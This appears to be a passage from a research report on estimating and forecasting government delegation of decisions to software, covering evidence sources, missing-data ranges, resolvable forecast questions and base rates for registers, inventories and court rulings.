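The handbook ran tests of this kind on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranked 72 countries. When the method of adding up the components was held fixed, the weighting scheme alone explained about 21% of the variation in how far countries moved from their original ranks, and the choice of expert to supply the weights explained another 20%. The treatment of missing data explained 0.1%, even though one method gave Malaysia an unrealistic number of patents. This is only one index, but the result agrees with the three-class example.

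Other indices have been more robust. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* found the same broad regional pattern with equal weights as with its severity weights. Results for individual countries can be less stable. Adams and colleagues recalculated their index of responsible AI in many ways, and among the versions that used linear models, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

A high correlation between two versions of an index can hide large changes in a country's rank. Ravallion describes a test of the World Bank's Doing Business index in which the original and alternative rankings had a correlation of 0.98, yet one country apparently fell from about 50th to 80th. Researchers should therefore publish the highest and lowest totals from their tests, with the assumptions behind each.

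### Ranking the sources

A source can show how much governments have delegated or whether delegation is increasing or decreasing, or it can give early warning of a change. The ranking below is new and puts the sources closest to actual decisions first.

| Rank | Source | Reveals | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency counts by type of decision | Level, and direction if repeated | Supply N, A and sometimes R |
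| 2 | Audits, inquiries and court findings | Level, often for one system | Correct a grade or count, or provide evidence on f |
| 3 | Algorithm registers | Direction | Identify systems whose decisions need counting |
| 4 | OECD surveys | Direction, weakly | Identify countries to investigate |
| 5 | Laws | Early warning | Show which classes might change, and when |
| 6 | Contracts and tenders | Early warning | Supply a planned grade |
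| 7 | Announcements | Early warning | Prompt a search for better evidence |

An audit that does its own count of decisions, as Sweden's does, belongs in the first row. Registers rank below audits partly because their coverage is uneven. A few agencies can also dominate a register. Das and Guha found that five organisations supplied 58.2% of the records in the US inventory, so the inventory's growth may reflect what those five chose to report.

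Laws rank low because their text doesn't show what agencies do. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework for responsible AI, and in 45% in the Global South. These figures show how far practice can lag behind a published rule, but they don't measure how often agencies use a power to automate, because the frameworks mostly concern safeguards.

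### When the sources disagree

If a register grows from 200 to 300 systems while the automated share of benefit decisions stays at 30%, the researcher should first check whether both sources cover the same agencies, years and kinds of software. Das and Guha likewise warn against automatically assuming that either of two lists is correct.

If the definitions match, the figure comes from the higher-ranked source, and the lower-ranked one can only prompt a check. The estimate for benefits stays at 30%. The extra entries may come from late registration, advisory tools, or new systems that decide very few cases.

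The rule needs one exception. If an agency reports no delegated decisions but a register entry describes software that refuses applicants by itself, the reported zero is probably wrong, though the entry doesn't show the correct percentage. The researcher should treat the decisions the system might handle as unknown until the agency explains the discrepancy.

If two sources of equal rank give ranges for the same class and year, and both are sound, the true share must lie where the ranges overlap. Ranges of 30% to 60% and 45% to 80%, for example, place it between 45% and 60%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains this method with survival rates and shows that the narrowest range doesn't always determine the answer. Ranges of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100% leave 50% to 60%, and the narrowest, 40% to 70%, doesn't affect the result.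 If two ranges don't overlap, at least one source is wrong or they measure different things. Averaging the ranges would hide the problem, so the researcher should publish both.

### Carrying missing data as a range

Some agencies will not answer. If U is the number of decisions about which nobody has information, the lower bound stays at A / N and the upper bound becomes:

(A + fR + U) / N

This treats unknown decisions the same way as "unknown" grades on the authority scale. Manski describes the same basic method for missing outcomes, where the range is as wide as the missing share. Publishing U / N separately lets readers see how much of the width comes from missing answers and how much from doubts about human review.

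If the benefits agency in the example published only its total of one million decisions, the case-weighted range would widen from 87–90% to 84–95%, and the range with equal class weights would widen from 42–57% to 32–72%. Leaving the agency out would give a case-weighted figure of 94%, which looks precise but is above the 87–90% range calculated from the full data.

Leaving a non-reporting agency out of the estimate assumes that its data are what statisticians call "missing at random". Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible for observational data. An agency may report nothing because it automates no decisions and has never needed to count them, or because it is defending a controversial system in court.

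A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If the benefits agency reported a 30% share two years ago and nothing suggests that it has withdrawn any automation since, a researcher might assume that the share has not fallen. The case-weighted range would then be 87% to 95%. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but make them less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The published table should therefore give the range both with and without the assumption.

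Missing data also makes changes in the total harder to detect. If the agency provides no data for two years and the range moves from 84–95% to 85–96%, total delegation could have risen or fallen. Researchers can still measure the change in fines and permits, and they should report it for those two classes alone.

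## Writing forecast questions that can be resolved

Forecasters call a question resolvable if someone can later settle it as yes or no without an argument. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a website that scores people's forecasts, recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test that a clairvoyant should be able to give a definite answer. "Will governments hand power to algorithms?" fails this test because even someone who knew every fact about the future would have to ask what counts as power.

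### What a question needs

Even a question that a clairvoyant could answer needs published data to be resolved. In 2023 the Dutch government aimed to have every high-risk AI system in its algorithm register in 2025, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2023). In June 2026 the register listed 41. Without a reliable count of how many it should list, we can't tell whether the government met its aim. A forecaster can therefore ask about the number of entries, but not about whether the register is complete.

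Each question needs a named resolution source and a date that allows for delays. US agencies originally had until 2 December 2025 to publish their AI inventories. FedScoop reports that the deadline moved to 28 January 2026 after the government shutdown. The combined inventory followed in April. A question about the combined total that closed on 31 December 2025 would have resolved no, regardless of how agencies were using AI.

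The writer also has to decide whether a question is about what a source reports or about the underlying fact. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, it is about the fact unless the author specifies otherwise. Suppose an inventory lists 480 high-impact cases and an auditor later finds 40 that agencies left out. A question asking whether there are at least 500 would resolve no by the published count but yes by the actual number. For inventories and surveys, the published number is usually better because it settles the question quickly. For a court ruling, the fact is better because any reliable copy of the judgment can settle the question.

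A fallback determines how a forecast question is handled if its source changes or stops. The 2024 US inventory recorded whether certain AI systems could act without direct human involvement, but the 2025 edition did not. A question based on that field would have needed a second source or a rule voiding it.

Undefined terms cause most of the arguments over how forecast questions resolve. On the prediction market Manifold, people disagreed about the question *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?* because the courts' planned tool would propose text for rulings. One commenter objected that judges would still be responsible for the decision. Defining "delegated decision" in the question would have settled this.

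Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* also warns of "spurious resolutions", in which an event satisfies a question's wording but not its intent. For example, if a question counts systems that "issue decisions", a program that prints letters after an official has decided might qualify. Writers can't foresee every case. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes the alternatives as writing the details in advance, or stating principles and a procedure for settling details later. It makes sense for questions about delegation to do both, by listing the likely edge cases and naming someone to apply the definition of a delegated decision to the rest.

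Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Grading a system on the authority scale takes longer, so researchers should publish the grades first and use that publication as the resolution source.

### Rewriting a vague question

The answer to "Will AI make government decisions by 2030?" is arguably already yes. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes AI as "already pervading many aspects of democratic government". But someone who thinks that only a machine acting alone "makes" a decision could still answer no. The table fixes the question's problems one at a time.

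| Wording | What the change settles | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI issue binding decisions without an official by 2030? | Chatbots and drafting tools no longer count | People disagree about what AI is |
| Will software issue binding decisions without an official by 2030? | Rules engines count | Swedish agencies did this long ago |
| Will software issue income tax assessments in Baden-Württemberg without an official by 2030? | One place and one type of decision | It already does |
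| Will it issue at least 25% of them? | The answer is uncertain, since the figure for 2025 was 18% | No period |
| Will it issue at least 25% of them in 2028? | One calendar year | No source |

The finished question adds the source, edge cases and fallback:

> Will software close at least 25% of income tax cases in Baden-Württemberg without an official in calendar year 2028? The question resolves on the percentage that the state's finance ministry publishes, including in replies to the state parliament, using the same definition as its 18% figure for 2025. A case counts if no official acted on it before the assessment went out, even if the taxpayer later objects. If the ministry has not published this figure by 30 June 2029, the question writer will request it. If no figure is available by 31 December 2029, or only one that uses a different definition, the question is void.

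The rewritten question leaves out AI because the share of cases closed without an official and the use of learned models are separate matters. Metaculus advises splitting a broad theme into several specific questions, and a question about learned models appears below.

### What forecasters already ask

The closest existing question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, including one on "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. It resolves yes if AI systems do any of the following in one country:

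- freeze assets of at least 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

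These thresholds measure mass harm, so a government could automate every benefit refusal without reaching them. Robodebt probably wouldn't have counted either, because it raised debts rather than freezing accounts. The wording also requires AI to be "responsible" for some of the restrictions, but it is unclear how much an official may contribute.

Forecasts for this event vary widely. Eight highly accurate forecasters, seven of whom held Good Judgment's official "Superforecaster" title, gave it 16% on average, and five AI experts gave it 37%. Sixteen people on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put it at 7.9% in January 2025. Manifold's market with the same title was at 34%, and a commenter there objected that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by the title. None of these numbers is a good starting point for forecasting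 ordinary delegation, because the groups are small and the forecasts are from different dates.

Other questions are less closely related to delegation. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will artificial intelligence be mentioned in a constitution* (2022) is 2039, but a constitution could mention AI to forbid it from deciding anything. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's regular expert panel in 2026 covered catastrophes, cybercrime losses, authoritarianism and restrictions on the release of AI models. Those topics do not include the share of government decisions that software makes.

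### A base rate for the Dutch register

A base rate for a growing count is a projection, and the answer can depend on which months the forecaster uses. On 5 June 2026 the register had 1,450 entries. It had gained about 54 a month in the second half of 2025 and about 24 a month since then. There are roughly 19 months from that date to the end of 2027:

- 1,450 + 19 × 24 = 1,906
- 1,450 + 19 × 54 = 2,476

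The count reaches 2,000 entries in April 2027 at the faster rate and in May 2028 at the slower one. A question about reaching 2,000 by the end of 2027 would therefore resolve yes at the faster rate and no at the slower one.

A longer record helps to choose between them. The register opened with 109 entries in December 2022 and had 291 by mid-February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), a gain of about 13 a month. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer gives 675 entries for 1 January 2025. From then until June 2026, the register gained an average of about 45 entries a month. At that rate, it would have about 2,305 by the end of 2027.

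Registration backlogs give reason to expect another burst of entries. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), one ministry said it planned to register all its impactful algorithms by the end of 2026. The Tax Administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 entries when the finance ministry wrote to the Tweede Kamer, and the benefits service was due to register its own in 2026. The monthly rate should fall once officials have cleared these backlogs. The simplest check is the current total. The register would have about 1,594 entries by early December 2026 at the slower rate and about 1,774 at the faster one.

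High-risk systems made up 41 of the entries, or 2.8%. If that share held, there would be 54 at the end of 2027 at the slower rate and 70 at the faster one. A threshold of 60 lies between the two. But the share may well fall, because several large bodies have few or none to add. The Tax Administration reported none, and the education ministry had found none when it wrote to the Tweede Kamer. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had one among nine newly published algorithms.

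### A base rate for a court ruling

For an event that happens or doesn't, forecasters can count how often it happened in past years. The simple fraction breaks down when the count is zero, since it implies that the event is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this:

chance next year = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of years observed and s is the number in which the event happened. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then averages those chances, giving more weight to those that better fit the record. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

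Suppose the event is a ruling by the highest court of Australia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands or the United States that a scheme of delegated decisions was unlawful. The cases collected so far include no such ruling from 2016 to 2025. MiDAS reached a state supreme court, the SyRI ruling came from a district court, and the Australian government settled the Robodebt class actions. With s = 0 and n = 10, the chance of such a ruling in one year is 1/12, or about 8%.

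For the four years from 2027 to 2030, the forecaster multiplies the chances that nothing happens. Each quiet year makes the next one slightly more likely to be quiet as well:

11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 = 11/15, or 73%

The chance of at least one ruling is therefore 27%, but a fuller search could change this estimate. If researchers went through all five countries' case law and found one ruling in those ten years, it would rise to 48%.

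The formula also starts too high for rare events, because with no data it gives a 50% chance each year. Another common choice, adding half an imaginary yes and half an imaginary no, lowers the four-year figure from 27% to 15%. A starting probability of 20% allows for the possibilities that a ruling could have been missed and that the event may be very rare.

### Nine questions for 2027 to 2030

The questions below are new. Their probabilities are judgements that start from a base rate where one exists, and forecasters should revise them as evidence arrives. Each question's period includes the full opening day and the full closing day.

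> **Tax assessments.** Will software close at least 25% of income tax cases in Baden-Württemberg without an official in calendar year 2028?

The automated share must rise by about 2.3 percentage points a year to go from 18% to 25% in three years. The share at Brazil's benefits agency rose by nearly 13 points in one year, but a new tax deduction can lower the share by sending more returns to staff. With only one year of data for Baden-Württemberg, 40% is a reasonable starting probability. A yes would show that officials handled a smaller share of real decisions, but it would not show whether the software could refuse a deduction.

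> **US high-impact cases.** Will the combined US federal inventory for 2026 list at least 500 use cases labelled exactly "high-impact"?

The question is resolved using OMB's data file as it stands 30 days after first publication, which allows time for agencies that file late. Cases "presumed high-impact" but later ruled out do not count. If OMB has not published a combined file by 30 November 2027, the question writer adds up the agencies' own files on 31 December 2027. If OMB has abolished the high-impact label, the question is void.

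The 2025 inventory had 445 such cases, 27% more than the nearest equivalent a year earlier. Another 27% rise would give 565. But FedScoop reports that some agencies removed the label from cases around a compliance deadline in April 2026, and agencies can now drop cases they retired earlier. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell". These problems lower the probability to 55%. A yes would show that agencies labelled more cases, but those could include systems whose output an official reviews.

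> **Dutch high-risk entries.** Will the Dutch Algorithm Register list at least 60 high-risk AI systems on 31 December 2027?

The question resolves by the "High-Risk AI-system" count on the Algorithm Register's dashboard. The first fallback is an archived copy of the dashboard from the following seven days. The second could be the government's annual report on its operations, which the state secretary for justice, Struycken, has used to report progress on registration. A product with several entries counts once for each entry. A system counts as high-risk if the register labels it that way, whatever happens to EU law. This rule matters because the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote that the EU's high-risk requirements could start in 2026 or 2027, depending on negotiations.

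The projections of 54 and 70 fall on either side of the threshold. Because large bodies have reported so few high-risk systems, 40% is a better starting probability than 50%. A yes resolution would mean fuller registration, more use, or a change in how officials classify systems.

> Will the OECD's next digital government survey show at least nine open algorithm registers among the 36 member countries covered in the last round?

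The question resolves from the OECD's published table if it appears by 31 December 2029, and is void otherwise. In the last round, the OECD counted six countries with an open register and 11 with a formal transparency standard. The question covers only the same 36 countries because the United States did not take part, and if it joined, its existing inventory could raise the total even if no government had changed its practice. There is no earlier count from which to estimate a trend. Norway already has a register but was not among the six, so it might raise the count just by answering the survey differently. EU rules may also encourage other countries to open registers, so 60% is a reasonable probability for a yes. A yes would mean either that governments disclose more or that they answered the survey more completely.

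> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will the national parliament of any OECD country pass a law that expressly lets a model trained on data refuse an application or impose a penalty without an official acting on the case?

The source is the country's official gazette or law database. General permissions like Sweden's do not count, nor do ministerial regulations or state laws. A law counts once it has passed, even if it takes effect later, but its text must contain the permission. If a technical term leaves doubt about whether the law covers learned models, whoever resolves the question follows the official explanatory notes.

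None of the five laws permitting automation in Sweden, Germany, Finland, Italy and Britain meets this test. Treating them as trials gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance that the next law of this kind will. The chance is higher because the question covers several years and many parliaments, but lower because most legislatures that wanted more automation would probably write a law that names no technology. Together these adjustments bring the estimate to about 12%. A yes would show that a parliament had accepted the idea, but not that an agency had acted on it.

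> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will the High Court of Australia or the supreme court of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands or the United States rule unlawful a government scheme in which software made decisions without an official?

The question is resolved from the text of the judgment, in the court's own database or any reliable copy. Interim orders, settlements and rulings that only order disclosure do not count. A ruling against one person's decision counts only if its reasoning applies to the whole scheme. The American humanities grants would not qualify, because officials drew up the lists and sent the letters. The starting probability is 20%, for the reasons above. A yes would show that software had made decisions, perhaps many years before the ruling.

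> **Override rates.** By 31 December 2029, will a national agency in an OECD country publish, for two consecutive years, how often its officials departed from an algorithm's recommendation when making binding decisions?

The source must be a document from the agency, an auditor or parliament that gives either the number of departures and the total number of recommendations, or the resulting percentage. The figures must cover the same system in two years, both after 2025. Without the two-year condition, the question could resolve yes on isolated figures like those already available from Canada and Spain.

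Those figures show that agencies can produce the number, but neither is part of a regular series. Few agencies have a reason to start one, so a probability of 25% seems right. A yes would help researchers study human review, although they could conclude little from the rate alone.

Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will a national agency in an OECD country stop letting software issue a type of decision without an official, after issuing at least 100,000 decisions of that type this way in the previous calendar year?

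An agency statement, audit or court record must establish both the volume and the withdrawal by 31 December 2030. A pause counts if it lasts 12 months. Replacing one program with another that also decides alone does not count, nor does barring only one ground for refusal. Ending the Dutch police's neighbourhood crime predictions, which Privacy-Web's *Algorithms and Models* lists, would not count either, because predicting crime in an area is not a binding decision.

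Robodebt may have been large enough to qualify in 2019. Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance over three years if it was (one event in ten years) and 21% if it wasn't (none). A starting forecast of 30% lies between the two. A yes resolution would show that delegation had fallen, but a no would be only weak evidence that no system had been stopped, because agencies also withdraw systems without telling anyone.

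> **Refusals by a learned model.** By 31 December 2030, will a public source establish that a national agency in an OECD country used a learned model to issue at least 1,000 refusals or penalties in one calendar year, with no official involved in issuing them?

The source can be the agency, a national auditor, a court or an official inquiry, and the calendar year must be 2026 or later. The model's own output must determine the result. A tool that suggests new written rules does not count, nor does one that reads a document and passes the contents to a written rule. If officials received the cases but only approved them, the system stays at grade 2 and does not count.

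The systems for which there is clear evidence of delegation so far are mostly rule-based, and none is known to meet this test. Zero cases in ten years would again imply a 27% chance of at least one over four years. AI has become far more capable, which raises the probability, but legal limits and slow disclosure lower it, so 30% is a reasonable starting estimate. A yes would be the most direct evidence here that governments had given AI authority over people.

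### Testing the method on a past question

A question can be resolvable and still reveal little about delegation. Suppose that in December 2024, when OMB's first published total was 1,757, someone had asked whether the 2025 inventory would list more than 3,000 use cases. The question would have had a clear source and threshold, and it would have resolved yes, since the inventory listed 3,611.

The answer depended on increases at two agencies. Without NASA's increase of 407 cases, which the agency attributed to reporting, the total would still have been 3,204. Without the Energy Department's increase of 261 as well, it would have been 2,943, below the threshold of 3,000, and the question would have resolved no. The share of cases with a high-impact or equivalent label fell from about 16% to 12%, partly because the definition changed. The total alone could not show whether software had gained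 authority over any decision.

A question about Brazil's benefits agency would have done better. In early 2022, a forecaster could have asked whether software would make at least 20% of that year's decisions on the five benefits for which auditors later published figures. The share more than doubled, to 24.5%, so the question would have resolved yes, reflecting a real increase. But the figures came from an audit that the forecaster could not have counted on. Without an information request as a fallback, the question might never have resolved.

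McCaslin and colleagues measure this difference as the "value of information", meaning how much an answer is expected to change a person's belief about a larger question. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that most rich countries will let learned models refuse benefits by 2040. An inventory question with even odds might move that to 21% on a yes and 19% on a no, a change of one point either way. A question with a 30% chance of yes might move it to 50% on a yes and about 7% on a no. The expected change is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 13, or about 18 points. These numbers are invented, but forecasters can use the same calculation to compare questions before spending time on them.

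### Pairing weak questions with stronger ones

Five of the nine proposed questions share the weakness of the inventory question, because each could resolve yes without showing that software decides anything.

| Question | Starting probability | Would a yes show that software decides? | Companion for a weak question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessments | 40% | Yes | |
| US high-impact cases | 55% | No | Do at least 5 of 50 randomly chosen high-impact cases reach grade 3 or above? |
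| Dutch high-risk entries | 40% | No | Do at least three high-risk entries added since June 2026 reach grade 3 or above? |
| OECD registers | 60% | No | Do more of the same countries report tax assessments issued without an official? |
| A statute for learned models | 12% | No, only that it may | Does an agency in that country report such refusals within three years? |
| A top court | 20% | Yes, in the past | |
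| Override rates | 25% | No | Do officials at the same agency catch at least half of a set of planted errors? |
| A large withdrawal | 30% | Yes, until it stopped | |
| Refusals by a learned model | 30% | Yes | |

A companion question should cover the same country and period as the weak question, and the writer should publish both before either has an answer. The American companion uses a sample of all high-impact cases, not just new ones, because FedScoop reports that some agencies don't keep the identification numbers needed to follow a case from year to year. Someone would have to commission the grading. Cases graded "unknown" should not count towards the five.

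Forecasters can then read the two answers together. If the Dutch register reaches 60 high-risk systems but fewer than three of the new ones decide alone, the growth came mostly from advisory tools or from entries too vague to grade. If it stays below 60 but three new entries describe systems that refuse people without an official's involvement, delegation has become more visible. The start dates in those entries would show whether the systems were new.
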